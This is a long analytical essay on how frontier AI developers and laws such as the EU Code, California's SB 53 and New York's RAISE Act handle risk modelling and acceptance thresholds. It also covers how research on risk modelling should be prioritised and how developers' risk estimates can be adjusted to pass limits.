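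Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets out a process similar to the Code's. The company identifies risks, assesses the inherent risk, applies safeguards, assesses the residual risk, and then makes "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" (Google DeepMind, 2025). To assess residual risk properly, a developer needs some account of how the safeguards interrupt the path to harm. However, Stelling and colleagues found that the version of the framework they reviewed did not define "heightened risk" or "severe harm". Google DeepMind set no acceptance criteria for misalignment, the risk that an AI model pursues goals its developer did not intend, because it considered the relevant capability levels exploratory.

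xAI is the weaker example, although it published a more detailed risk model than the other three. Its framework breaks the use of AI to design a biological or chemical weapon into five concrete steps, which Stelling and colleagues call the leading practice in the industry. It also sets a numerical harm threshold for misuse of more than 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure.

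But xAI left out most of what should follow from the analysis, and a good risk model has little influence on what the company does if no result triggers action. On security, xAI said only that it had "appropriate" standards. It also said that it "may" temporarily shut down a system whose risks were material and unjustifiable. An earlier draft had contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber abilities. xAI then removed the thresholds from the final version of August 2025.

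### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the amount at which the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they set and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, apply safeguards, and manage the risks of using their AI models internally.

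When such a developer releases a new AI model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any risk assessments of its internal use of models, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule.

The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that an AI model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of these forms:

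- The AI model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The AI model carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- The AI model evades the control of its developer or user.

The ransomware example would fall outside this definition. Human criminals direct the attacks, and the AI model adds about 25 successful ones a year, each costing about EUR 4 million. Even if the added losses reached EUR 5 billion a year, no single attack would come near the limit. A signatory of the Code could still have to assess the same risk under cyber offence. The Code also covers harmful manipulation, which has no equivalent in the Californian definition.

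SB 53 has no counterpart to the Code's separate steps for risk modelling and risk estimation. A developer has to judge what is "foreseeable and material", but the law does not prescribe a method, require the method to be state of the art, or forbid the release of a model whose risk is unacceptable. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, including violations of the developer's own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that what would count as a violation remains unclear. It would be easier to show that a developer had broken a precise acceptance criterion than a promise to act "as appropriate".

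New York nearly adopted a stricter rule. The version of its RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from releasing an AI model that would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". It defined this as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused or materially enabled by an AI model in specified ways. The prohibition would have put a vague acceptance criterion into law, and a developer accused of breaching it would have needed a risk model to defend itself. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the law, including its definition of harm, close to California's. The law takes effect in January 2027.

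Developers now have to assess harm against several different limits.

| Document | Level of harm |
|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident |
| RAISE Act, as first passed | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage |
| xAI's framework, for misuse | More than 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage |
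| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons | Consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

OpenAI's compliance document defines systemic risk as more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage from a single incident, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. If that report is accurate, OpenAI is using California's thresholds for its European duties too. These thresholds suit manipulation poorly, since a campaign that swung an election might kill nobody and destroy no property. The financial threshold is also at least a hundred times lower than the one in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, so a cyberattack that cost $5 billion would meet the compliance document's threshold but not the Preparedness Framework's.

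Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning in its own policy and leaves the statutory definitions to separate compliance documents. A numerical risk model could serve all these definitions. A developer could use a single distribution of losses to calculate the chances of losses exceeding $1 billion and $100 billion, whereas it would have to reconsider a label such as "severe" for each definition.

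### How the published frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at SaferAI, scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria. They took the criteria from an earlier proposal that adapts risk management in aviation, nuclear power and other industries to AI. Each score runs from 0%, for a practice the company does not mention, to 100%, for an exemplary commitment. A company that says it "will" do something scores higher than one that says it "may consider" it. One researcher first scored three of the four dimensions and another scored the fourth, governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores.

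The four dimensions are risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance, each worth a quarter of the total score. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, ahead of OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. Risk modelling makes up 40% of risk identification, and therefore 10% of the total. It has three parts: whether the company uses and publishes risk models for every risk it has identified, how well it defines its method, and whether outsiders validate the results.

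| Score | Meta | xAI | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk models used and published (40%) | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Method (40%) | 39% | 2% | 21% | 9% | 9% |
| Outside validation (20%) | 25% | 50% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Risk modelling, combined | 41% | 31% | 29% | 18% | 13% |
| Whole framework | 21% | 16% | 34% | 33% | 20% |

Meta leads the other developers because its framework starts from the harm. It names catastrophic outcomes, describes scenarios that could lead to them, and lists the abilities an AI model would need. One outcome is a fully automated break-in to a well-protected corporate network. In the scenario, the attack ends in ransom or the theft of important secrets, at a much lower cost than criminals would pay on the black market. The model would need to solve complex hacking exercises as reliably as a professional. Readers can therefore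 see the reason for Meta's capability thresholds, although Meta gives no probability for any step.

None of the twelve companies published probability or severity scores for its risk models. None stated its risk tolerance as a combination of the two, such as a less than 1% chance per year of damage above $500 million, so all scored zero on that criterion. Cohere does label the likelihood and severity of various harms from low to very high, and NVIDIA multiplies likelihood, severity and observability into a score. But neither appears to connect its ratings to scenarios that explain how the harm would occur.

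A lack of risk models can also lead a company to ignore a risk. Cohere excludes radiological and nuclear risks and the risk that AI models act or replicate autonomously, partly because existing studies often lack clear threat models. Weak evidence justifies doubting a high estimate of these risks, but it doesn't show that they are low. Better research could change which risks Cohere includes, and would matter more there than a slightly more precise estimate of a risk the company already tracks.

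The gaps between companies suggest where they could improve by copying each other. A company that adopted the best practice found among the twelve would score 75% on governance, where the median is 20%. It would score only 49% on risk modelling, not far above Meta, and only 23% on setting a risk tolerance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that risk analysis may need methods that are still under development. That partly explains the low scores, but the scores measure what companies adopt, not what researchers have worked out. Murray and colleagues' cyber method already provides step-by-step probabilities, but it would not raise a company's score until the company committed to using something like it.

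The ratings have other limits. Stelling and colleagues judged only whether a commitment was present, not how good it was or whether the company kept it. For example, xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results, but released Grok 4 without the usual published report on the AI model and its tests. The ratings also depend on the choice of criteria. SaferAI favours numerical risk modelling, and it helped write the framework of G42, which came third. AI Lab Watch, another rating project, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5% because it considered much more than the published frameworks.

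The scores are also partly out of date. Stelling and colleagues assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, before the company introduced Risk Reports and dropped its pause pledge. They did not score OpenAI's new compliance document. The Risk Reports would probably raise Anthropic's score for risk modelling, while the conditional commitments to delay would probably lower its score for halting development when safeguards are inadequate.

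### What the public cannot see

A developer may have made an estimate even if its public framework doesn't include one. Frameworks describe standing procedures, and the analysis of a particular AI model belongs in other documents. Under the Code, that analysis goes in the Model Report, which developers send to the AI Office rather than the public. OpenAI says it develops threat models, and the AI Office may have read them, but outsiders cannot check their quality.

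Anthropic has gone further by promising public Risk Reports. It may redact material for legal reasons or to protect intellectual property, public safety or privacy, but must disclose that each redaction exists. At least 200 employees receive the full version. Outside experts must review a report only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests it, or if the report covers a model that has crossed the research threshold and the redactions prevent readers from judging Anthropic's conclusions. The reviewers comment publicly on the strength of the reasoning and whether the redactions were justified.

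Developers have good reason to keep parts of a risk model secret, because a detailed account of which step in making a biological weapon is hardest, and how an AI model helps with it, could guide an attacker. This reason is much weaker for the final estimate, because knowing that a given loss has a 1% to 5% chance of happening each year would be of almost no use to a criminal. A developer could publish that range while withholding the pathway. The AI Office may not have such figures either, since the Code also allows estimates in words.

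## Policy relevance and scientific tractability as reasons to prioritise research

Developers have to produce risk models whether or not researchers have found a reliable way to make them, which is a reason to do more research on the methods. But the same money and people could go to other AI safety work, such as better safeguards, better tests of dangerous abilities, or studies of how AI models work internally. Choosing between these options requires criteria for judging which research is most worthwhile.

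Funders in the effective altruism movement, which tries to do as much good as possible with a given budget, often compare problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness. Importance is how much good solving the problem would do, tractability is how much progress each added unit of research effort is likely to bring, and neglectedness is how little other people are doing about the problem. Neglectedness matters because early researchers usually find the easiest gains, and because funding work that somebody else is about to do is wasteful.

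Policy relevance is the degree to which regulators or developers would use a research result and make better decisions because of it. It differs from importance, though the two are easy to confuse. The danger that terrorists could use an AI model to make a pathogen is important even if no official reads a study of it, but the study is policy relevant only if someone who controls the model's release or safeguards would act on it. Conversely, if a law made companies report a trivial figure, they would use a better way of calculating it, but hardly anyone would benefit.

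For a single project, these considerations combine roughly as follows:

value of funding = importance × chance of success × chance of use × chance that nobody else would do it in time

The chance of success reflects tractability, the chance of use reflects policy relevance, and the last term reflects neglectedness. The formula ignores the possibility that a project partly succeeds. But it does show that a project with no chance of success is worth nothing, however much people want the result.

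### Weinberg's criteria for choosing between fields

In *Criteria for scientific choice* (1964; first published in 1963), Weinberg asked how a government should divide its money between fields as different as oceanography and high-energy physics. He directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory and expected that the demands of science would eventually exceed what society could provide. *What Criteria Should Be Used to Establish Funding Priorities?* (Bromley, 2003) summarises his criteria. The internal criteria are whether a field is ready for exploitation and whether its scientists are competent, and the external criteria are technological, social and scientific merit. Scientists who expect society to pay for their work have to satisfy external criteria too.

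Weinberg listed scientific merit as an external criterion because he meant how much a field contributes to its neighbours. Most people would use the phrase for the soundness and readiness of the work itself. AI risk modelling looks weak on readiness, since experts do not agree on a method. It may do better on its contribution to neighbouring fields, because a good risk model would help evaluators choose which abilities to test and help safeguard designers choose which step of an attack to block. "Scientific merit" here covers both senses, so it includes everything that makes research worth doing apart from a regulator's or developer's need for the result.

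### The argument from regulatory demand

The case for moving risk modelling up the list because of the rules has four premises.

1. Rules will make developers produce risk estimates whatever the state of the science.
2. The estimates affect decisions about release and safeguards.
3. Added research would improve the estimates in time to matter.
4. Developers and the contractors they pay would not do that research anyway.

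If all four are true, regulatory demand raises the priority of research on risk modelling. If one is false, the right response depends on which. If the estimates do not affect decisions, better estimates would only improve the paperwork, and reformers would do more good by changing how developers decide. If research cannot improve the estimates in time, legislators have asked for something that nobody can supply, and they should change the requirement or warn readers about the figures. If companies would pay for the research themselves, public and charitable funders should leave it to them.

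Whether a method is ready "in time" depends on its use. One that takes five years to develop will be too late for many Model Reports, but it could still help developers set risk tiers and assess later AI models that could do more damage.

Rules can require developers to produce risk estimates without making a launch depend on them, and the Code largely takes this approach. The policy case for prioritising research is therefore strongest where an authority requires an estimate and also acts differently when the estimate is high.

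Even if all the premises hold, it follows only that risk modelling deserves a higher priority than it would have without the rules, not a higher priority than other safety research. The Code also requires capability evaluations and safeguards, and if the rules doubled the value of research on all three, their order of priority would stay the same. Risk modelling would rise in priority relative to the other two only if the rules added more value to research on it, perhaps because its available methods fall further short of what the rules require.

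### Three readings, and a law on earthquakes

The claim that regulatory demand raises the priority of risk modelling "independently of scientific merit" could mean that demand is a sufficient reason to do the research. It could also mean that demand multiplies the value of whatever progress is possible, or that it justifies work on exposing bad estimates even if good ones can't be produced.

Suppose a law required a country's geological survey to publish the date, place and size of the next large earthquake. Seismologists can estimate the chance of a large earthquake in a region over several decades, but they cannot predict its date.

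Demand is not enough by itself to make research a priority, whether on AI or on earthquakes. If it were, a law requiring dated earthquake predictions would make research on them a priority the day it passed, although nothing about the Earth or seismology had changed. A parliament could then make any hopeless project a priority by requiring its result.

If demand multiplies the value of possible progress, the law adds no value to work on dated predictions, because the value of possible progress there is zero. It does add value to related work that could succeed. For example, seismologists might find better ways to turn long-term probabilities into advice on where to reinforce buildings, and the survey might persuade the government to accept that advice instead of a date.

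Research that exposes bad estimates has a different justification, because the survey would have to publish dates even if they were worthless. Officials might evacuate a city for nothing, or relax precautions in the weeks the survey had not named. If large earthquakes strike about once in 50 years, a prediction that names a single week has about a 1 in 2,600 chance of coming true by luck, and testing the method on large earthquakes alone could take centuries. But if the method also claims to predict smaller earthquakes, and the region has ten a year, a few years of records could show whether it beats guessing. The law would make this research worth funding, and the research could succeed even if nobody ever learned to predict earthquakes.

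One similar way to expose weak AI risk estimates is sensitivity analysis, in which researchers vary a risk model's uncertain inputs and see how much the result changes. Jackson and colleagues point out that the conclusions may shift significantly within the plausible range of the inputs. A regulator who knew this would give the central estimate less weight.

Researchers can also look for what a risk model leaves out. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought that many current methods in effect give lower bounds, because they cover only some scenarios. In the ransomware example, the developer estimated EUR 102 million of added losses a year, against a possible limit of EUR 150 million. If the AI model also added EUR 60 million a year through fraud, the total would be EUR 162 million, but a developer that had modelled only ransomware would report losses within the limit.

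This kind of research is useful if researchers can find faults in developers' estimates and if someone will then trust those estimates less. It can be useful even if more work would not improve the estimates, so it may be most valuable for the risks that scientists understand least.

### Two projects compared

Suppose a funder can afford only one of two projects, and either would be worth 100 points if it succeeded and people used the result. Project A would develop a method for estimating the chance that an AI model escapes its developer's control. Signatories of the Code have to assess this risk, so they would probably use a good method, but the problem is very hard. Project B would prove a mathematical result about a simple kind of learning system. It would probably succeed, but few developers would have a use for the result. The figures are invented, and each of the last three rows makes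 one change to the basic comparison.

| | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 10% | 80% |
| Chance of use after success | 60% | 5% |
| Expected value | 6 points | 4 points |
| If there is a 50% chance that a contractor would do A anyway | 3 points | 4 points |
| If developers might adopt a failed version of A | 1.5 points | 4 points |
| If success is also worth 5 points to other researchers in the case of B | 6 points | 8 points |

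Project A ranks above Project B in the basic comparison, although it is only one-eighth as likely to succeed. It would lose that lead if its chance of success fell below about 7%, if a contractor were fairly likely to do the work anyway, or if Project B had enough scientific merit in Weinberg's sense of helping other researchers.

The row on failed methods matters most for risk modelling. The assumption is that if Project A fails, there is a 10% chance that its method still looks convincing and developers adopt it, in which case society loses 50 points because the method hides a real danger. The expected loss is 4.5 points (0.9 × 0.1 × 50), or three-quarters of the project's value. Regulatory demand increases the chance that someone will use a good method, but a developer with a deadline may also use a bad one. A funder could reduce this loss by paying for independent criticism of the method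 as well as its development.

Bromley, who advised President George H. W. Bush on science, recommends scoring research from 1 to 10 on six questions and adding the scores, weighted if necessary. The topics include new understanding, effects on other sciences, and contributions to security or the economy. None of the questions is directly about how likely the research is to succeed.

Adding a seventh question on tractability would not fully solve the problem, because high demand could still make up for very low tractability. A project scoring 10 for demand and 1 for tractability would total 11 and outrank a project scoring 5 for each. If the funder multiplied the scores instead, the second project would win by 25 to 10. Multiplication treats demand as increasing the value of progress, rather than as nearly enough by itself, as addition does.

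### When better information goes unused

Regulatory demand is a poor guide to what people need to know to make good decisions. Sarewitz and Pielke (2007), in *The neglected heart of science policy*, explain the problem in terms of supply and demand. Research programmes supply results, and people who look for scientific information to help them make decisions create a demand for those results. A funder that wants research to serve a social purpose has to understand both sides and how they connect. Sarewitz and Pielke complain that funders hardly ever investigate this.

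More information may not improve a decision. It may be irrelevant, arrive too late, come in a form that does not suit the decision, or come from a source that the user does not trust. Even very successful research may not be enough. Scientists developed effective drugs against AIDS fairly quickly, but 90% of people with the disease had no reasonable prospect of receiving them, mostly because they or their countries could not afford them.

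Sarewitz and Pielke's main example is climate research in the United States, on which one federal programme spent more than $25 billion between 1989 and 2003. Policymakers intended the programme to provide usable knowledge, but scientific bodies set most of its agenda, and it was mainly relevant to international negotiations over emissions. Farmers, city planners, insurers and local emergency managers, who also had to make decisions about the climate, had little say in it.

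The proposed remedy is to study users and researchers separately and then compare the results. Surveys, case studies and workshops would show what different users decide and what information they could use. A similar study of the research would show what information it produces now and what more it could produce. Funders could then see where users would benefit from information that nobody supplies, and where useful information already exists but nobody uses it.

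The users of AI risk models would include launch committees at developers and staff at the AI Office, and they may not all need an estimate of annual damage in euros. An official deciding which of three safeguards to demand needs only their order of effectiveness. Jackson and colleagues note that two risk models could differ widely on annual damage and still rank interventions in the same order. Earlier estimates of the uplift in cyber crime sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. Figures that uncertain are of little use for deciding whether a risk falls below a limit, but they might be adequate for choosing a safeguard.

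Jackson and colleagues also think building a risk model can be useful before anyone adds numbers, because it makes assumptions explicit and shows which steps would hold an attacker back. So research can satisfy part of the demand without solving the hardest problem. A funder who asked only for accurate estimates of catastrophic risk would miss these more achievable benefits.

The supply of research can also influence the demand for it. Sarewitz and Pielke give the example of patients with spinal injuries who called for stem cell research partly because of what scientists had said about its promise. Other research might have helped them more. Something similar could happen with AI risk modelling, where SaferAI both develops and promotes numerical methods. SaferAI may well be right about their value, but if its advocacy leads a regulator to ask for numerical estimates, the request is not independent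 evidence that the estimates are useful.

### Questions that research may never answer

Weinberg (1972), in *Science and trans-science*, applied the term "trans-scientific" to questions of fact that people can ask of science but it cannot answer. One of his examples was whether a low dose of radiation increases mutations in mice. The dose was close to what regulators then accepted for groups of people, and a simple extrapolation from high doses suggested that it would raise the mutation rate by half a per cent. To test this directly, researchers would need about eight billion mice for 95% confidence, or 195 million for 60% confidence.

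Estimating the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident is another example, and it closely resembles AI risk modelling. Engineers list the ways the accident could happen and combine the failure rates of the parts involved. They may have good data on the parts, but they cannot prove that they have thought of every way the reactor could fail. If they estimate one accident per ten million years of reactor operation, nobody can check that figure by experience. Weinberg calculates that checking it would take something like 1,000 reactors running for 10,000 years.

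AI developers face the same difficulty with rare catastrophes. If each of ten companies had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing one each year, the average wait for the first would be about 100 years. By then, the AI models in use would have little in common with those in the original estimate. Jackson and colleagues point out that insurers can compare a flood model with flood records. But the catastrophes that AI risk models are meant to prevent have not happened, so validating the risk models this way would mean waiting for those catastrophes to occur.

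A letter in *Minerva*, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, replied that Weinberg had mixed questions science can never answer with questions it cannot answer with current knowledge. The premise that more research would improve the estimates depends on this distinction.

Researchers do not know well how likely a criminal group with an AI model's help is to break into a small firm's network, but they can run trials in which people attempt the task with and without the AI model. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing the trial results with the risk model's estimates before adding the results to the risk model, which would test one part of it without waiting for a catastrophe. The yearly chance that people permanently lose control of an AI system is much harder to study this way, and parts of the question may never have a scientific answer.

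Regulatory demand therefore supports different research for different risks. Where experiments are possible, as with many cyber attacks, it makes work on better estimates more valuable. For loss of control, there is a stronger case for research on how far anyone should trust developers' estimates. Weinberg would probably have approved of this research, since he thought a scientist's crucial role in such debates was to make clear where science ends. In the dispute over low doses of radiation, neither side was quite willing to say that the question was unresolvable.

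Weinberg also described how improving a technology can make an unanswerable question matter less. Regulators and their critics had argued over how much radiation people living near a nuclear plant could safely receive. Then engineers built reactors that emitted a hundredth or less of the original limit, and the exact danger at that limit became much less important. An AI developer might likewise find it cheaper to block a dangerous use than to estimate the damage. This is a good reason to fund research on safeguards ahead of risk modelling where an effective safeguard is achievable. Developers would still need at least a simple risk model to know which uses to block.

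Weinberg notes that engineers who do not know how a new alloy will behave make the structure stronger than it probably needs to be, and that the expense of overbuilding gives them a reason to collect data. The Code's safety margins work similarly. A better risk estimate might let a developer justify a smaller margin and launch with fewer restrictions, so developers have some reason to pay for the research themselves. To that extent, the premise that companies would not do this research anyway is weaker.

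### What is hard, and who should work on it

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reviews the literature on each stage of risk management, from planning to mitigation, and lists the unsolved problems. It sorts them into three kinds: those on which experts lack consensus, those where AI practice fits badly with established risk management, and those where people agree on what to do but do not do it properly. It also names the groups best placed to work on each problem.

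Three of the problems concern how to build risk models and present their results.

| Problem | Kind | Who should work on it |
|---|---|---|
| Covering enough scenarios, and the ways in which risks interact, with little historical data | No consensus | Developers' safety and risk modelling teams, researchers, experts in fields such as biosecurity |
| Combining test scores, usage data, incident reports and uplift studies in one risk model | Poor fit with established practice | Developers' teams, risk modelling researchers, companies that deploy the AI models, outside evaluators |
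| Presenting estimates so that people can use them, without hiding uncertainty or the variety of ways harm could happen | Poor fit with established practice | Developers' teams, researchers in risk modelling and measurement, experts in the relevant fields |

Ziosi and colleagues classify some problems as failures to apply agreed practice, such as how to encourage genuinely independent outside assessment, but they do not include any of the three in that group. On their account, developers are not simply refusing to use a good existing method, so enforcement would not produce good risk models without more research.

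However, developers' own teams appear in all three rows, so it is unclear whether anyone else needs to fund the research. The table leaves out regulators, although they have to read the results. This omission is strange for the problem of presenting estimates because, if Sarewitz and Pielke are right, researchers will find it hard to make an estimate useful without learning from the people who have to use it.

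Interactions between risks can quickly become harder to model as the number of inputs grows. A risk model with five inputs has ten pairs of inputs that might rise and fall together, and one with ten inputs has 45. Jackson and colleagues say that most current risk models treat the inputs as independent, although an AI model that is good at writing malicious software will probably also be good at hiding it. Including every connection could add so many uncertain figures that the result would be no more reliable. Some workshop participants preferred simpler risk models for this reason.

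The risks also differ in what makes them hard to measure. Ziosi and colleagues say that discrimination and violations of human rights are hard to estimate clearly, even in words or broad bands, while loss of control lacks relevant historical data. They warn that numerical scores can compress uncertainty and give a false sense of precision, especially when used to compare unlike risks or allocate a budget. Funders should therefore be careful about using risk model outputs to decide how much to spend on risk modelling.

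Neither Ziosi and colleagues nor Jackson and colleagues rank risk modelling against other kinds of AI safety research. Ziosi and colleagues say that a short list of problems in one area does not mean the area is less important or more developed, since researchers may not yet understand it well enough to say what is wrong. The number of problems under each heading is therefore not a reliable guide to an area's priority.

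Jackson and colleagues suggest priorities within risk modelling, including standards for reporting test results, benchmarks built around particular scenarios, ways to tell whether an estimate is a lower bound or a central estimate, and checks on whether AI-simulated experts give valid answers. Most of these are modest projects with a fair chance of success, which makes them better candidates than a general method for estimating catastrophe. Jackson and colleagues add that the most important near-term task is to set up arrangements for repeatedly developing, checking and revising risk models. More technical research alone would not achieve that.

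Some workshop participants also worried that risk modelling and AI evaluation were both short of resources. This is some evidence of neglect, but it comes from people who work in or near the field. Bromley had the same problem in the White House, where he read reports by scientists on their own fields and found that everything in them sounded worthy of more money. He had earlier chaired a survey of physics that set priorities among 69 parts of the subject. About 200 physicists took part, and he did not claim that they all agreed with the result. He says that the ranking made enemies but that budget officials welcomed it.

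### The case for ranking by merit alone

A funder could ignore the rules and rank projects by scientific merit. The philosopher Michael Polanyi defended a strong version of this view, which Sarewitz and Pielke summarise. He thought that scientists who choose their own problems work like a self-regulating market, and that steering them towards another purpose holds back science. Supporters add that nobody can predict which discoveries will be useful, so society does best to build up a reservoir of knowledge and draw on it later.

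Alan Waterman, the first director of the US National Science Foundation, was more moderate. In an essay in the anthology *Science, Public Policy and the Scientist Administrator*, he accepted that research with a practical purpose was necessary, but feared that it would crowd out other research. He estimated that roughly 80% of US money for basic research already came from funders who hoped for a practical benefit. Such research is easier to justify and tends to survive when budgets are tight. Waterman thought one danger was putting too much effort into practical problems that currently appear insoluble. He quoted the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who said that research is guided in the end by "what it is possible to learn".

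Rapid changes in AI rules strengthen this case. New York dropped its ban on releasing unreasonably risky AI models before the law took effect, and Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research twice in 2026. A research team that designed a method around either rule could have lost its users before finishing the work. Knowledge about how attackers use AI models, or how to get reliable judgements from experts, would remain useful under almost any rule. A funder who looked only at merit would be more likely to choose that kind of work.

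Sarewitz and Pielke reply that the history of technology does not support leaving science to itself. New technologies have often come before a deep understanding of the science behind them, and the people who wanted to use the technologies then created demand for better theory. Deliberate public investment helped produce advances in computing, aviation and agriculture, although some agricultural scientists at first resisted close ties with farmers to protect their independence. A developer that has to decide about a launch next month cannot wait the several decades that unplanned discoveries may take to become useful.

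Ranking by merit also requires difficult value judgements. Weinberg classed the choice of priorities within science as trans-scientific, because it concerns what is valuable rather than what is true. A committee that prefers an elegant general theory to a rough estimate of ransomware losses makes such a judgement, even if it never mentions regulation.

This reply does not answer the point about insoluble problems. Computing and aviation repaid the investment because engineers could make progress, whereas the same investment in predicting the dates of earthquakes would have achieved very little. Bromley describes a compromise suggested by the physicist Victor Weisskopf, who plotted a field's scores on internal criteria against its scores on external ones and argued that science makes the best progress when it advances on both together. For AI risk modelling, this would mean first setting aside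 estimates that nobody has a realistic way to improve, then using demand to choose among the remaining questions. Those questions would include the weaknesses of the estimates set aside, because developers would still use them in their reports.

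## How risk estimates can be adjusted to pass an acceptance threshold

The case for prioritising risk modelling assumes that risk estimates affect decisions about release and safeguards. If a developer decides to launch a model and then chooses assumptions that give an acceptable estimate, the estimate has not affected the decision, and a better modelling method would change very little.

The Code leaves room for signatories to adjust risk estimates to pass a threshold. A signatory sets its own acceptance criterion, picks the method, makes the estimate, judges whether the result passes, and earns the revenue if it does. The AI Office can question the outcome, but it starts from a document that the signatory wrote. The people making an estimate therefore know which result their employer would prefer and how far they are from it, although this does not prove that any developer has adjusted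 an estimate to pass.

### Getting under a limit of EUR 100 million

Suppose the developer in the ransomware example has decided that an AI model may add at most EUR 100 million a year to ransomware losses. It estimates that the model would add EUR 102 million, so the model fails. The table shows what happens when the developer changes a few inputs but keeps the baseline at EUR 80 million. All the figures are invented.

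| Assumptions with the AI model | Expected loss | Uplift | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 260 groups, 2.5 attempts, 7% success (original) | EUR 182 million | EUR 102 million | Fail |
| 260 groups, 2.5 attempts, 6.9% success | EUR 179.4 million | EUR 99.4 million | Pass |
| 240 groups, 2.3 attempts, 6% success | EUR 132 million | EUR 52 million | Pass |
| 280 groups, 2.7 attempts, 8% success | EUR 242 million | EUR 162 million | Fail |

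Lowering one input by a tenth of a percentage point, from 7% to 6.9%, is enough to pass the acceptance threshold. The outside reviewer in Murray and colleagues' test could not settle whether a step had a 50% or a 60% chance of success, so no reviewer would object to a change this small.

The choice of 240 groups, 2.3 attempts and 6% is more worrying. Each input still has AI helping the criminals, and 6% is well inside the range of 4% to 12% that the experts' answers implied. Yet because the baseline stays the same, a 27% fall in the expected loss becomes a 49% fall in the uplift. A pessimist could move the inputs about as far in the other direction and report EUR 162 million. Someone who saw only one of these figures could not tell whether the analyst was cautious or hopeful.

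The developer can also affect the result through less obvious choices about scenarios. It could split ransomware into attacks on small firms, with an uplift of EUR 60 million, and attacks on hospitals, with EUR 42 million, and compare each with the limit separately. The Code should prevent this, because a signatory must apply its criteria to each systemic risk as a whole and both scenarios belong to cyber offence. It is much harder to object when the developer leaves a scenario out, and Jackson and colleagues note that nobody has objective criteria for when a set of scenarios is sufficient.

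A developer can reduce the estimated uplift by raising or lowering the baseline, depending on what the experts estimate. If they directly estimate the success rate with the AI model, a higher baseline shrinks the uplift. Raising the success rate without AI from 5% to 5.2% would bring the uplift down to EUR 98.8 million. If the experts instead estimate percentage increases over the baseline, a lower baseline shrinks the uplift, and counting 195 groups instead of 200 would bring it to about EUR 99 million. Murray and colleagues' own count of groups for one scenario had a plausible range from 1 to 40, so a difference of five in 200 would attract no attention. Baselines will probably also get harder to check. Jackson and colleagues expect data on attacks without AI to become difficult to find as criminals adopt it.

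Choosing the experts matters as much as choosing the inputs. Suppose the 7% success rate is the average of five experts' answers: 6%, 6.5%, 7%, 7.5% and 8%. If the developer excludes the expert who said 8% for not knowing enough about small firms, the average falls to 6.75% and the uplift to EUR 95.5 million. A developer that uses simulated experts can also choose, for example, which AI model plays them and what instructions it receives. Jackson and colleagues consider the use of simulated experts circular, because the estimates come from the same kind of system as the one being assessed.

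The usual assumption that inputs are independent, which Jackson and colleagues call rarely justified, can also lower the estimate. In the ransomware example, suppose the AI model could be either nearly useless to criminals, with 200 groups and a 5% success rate, or very useful, with 320 groups and a 9% success rate. If the two cases are equally likely, the averages are still 260 groups and 7%. But the expected loss is EUR 194 million, the average of EUR 100 million and EUR 288 million, so the uplift is EUR 114 million. A developer that follows common practice and multiplies the averages will report an uplift of EUR 102 million, which is EUR 12 million too low.

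A safety margin protects against small adjustments. If the developer had to add 20% to its estimate before comparing it with the limit, EUR 99.4 million would become EUR 119 million and fail. But the estimate of EUR 52 million would rise only to EUR 63 million and still pass. The developer also sets the size of the margin, so it can adjust that too.

### Fraud, convenient assumptions and moved limits

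A developer that believes the success rate is 9% and reports 6% is committing fraud. According to the European Commission's page for Article 101 of the AI Act, developers can be fined for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, whether intentionally or through negligence. The AI Office therefore would not have to prove intent. The threat of a fine should discourage a developer from hiding a bad test result or an expert's answer. It should do much less to deter a developer from picking 6% from a range of 4% to 12% and explaining why, since nothing in that account would be incorrect.

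An estimate can drift towards the preferred answer without anyone intending to mislead. An analyst who gets EUR 102 million, just over the limit, will naturally go back and check the inputs. She may find that one source exaggerated the number of gangs, correct it, and arrive at EUR 97 million. If her first answer had been EUR 97 million, she would probably not have checked, and might have missed another source that understated the number. Each correction is honest, but the process favours low estimates because she stops checking once the result is under the limit.

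The Code's requirement for a written justification only partly deals with this. It makes the developer state its assumptions, which an official can then challenge. But the analyst can justify every input she used, and the official will not see the versions she discarded. The break-even value, the point an input has to reach before the result changes, would be more revealing. In the example, the AI model passes only if the success rate is below about 6.92%. If the developer had reported this break-even value alongside its estimate of 6.9%, the official would have seen that a slightly higher estimate would make the model fail. Signatories already have to state the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would fail, so the AI Office could reasonably ask for break-even values under the existing text.

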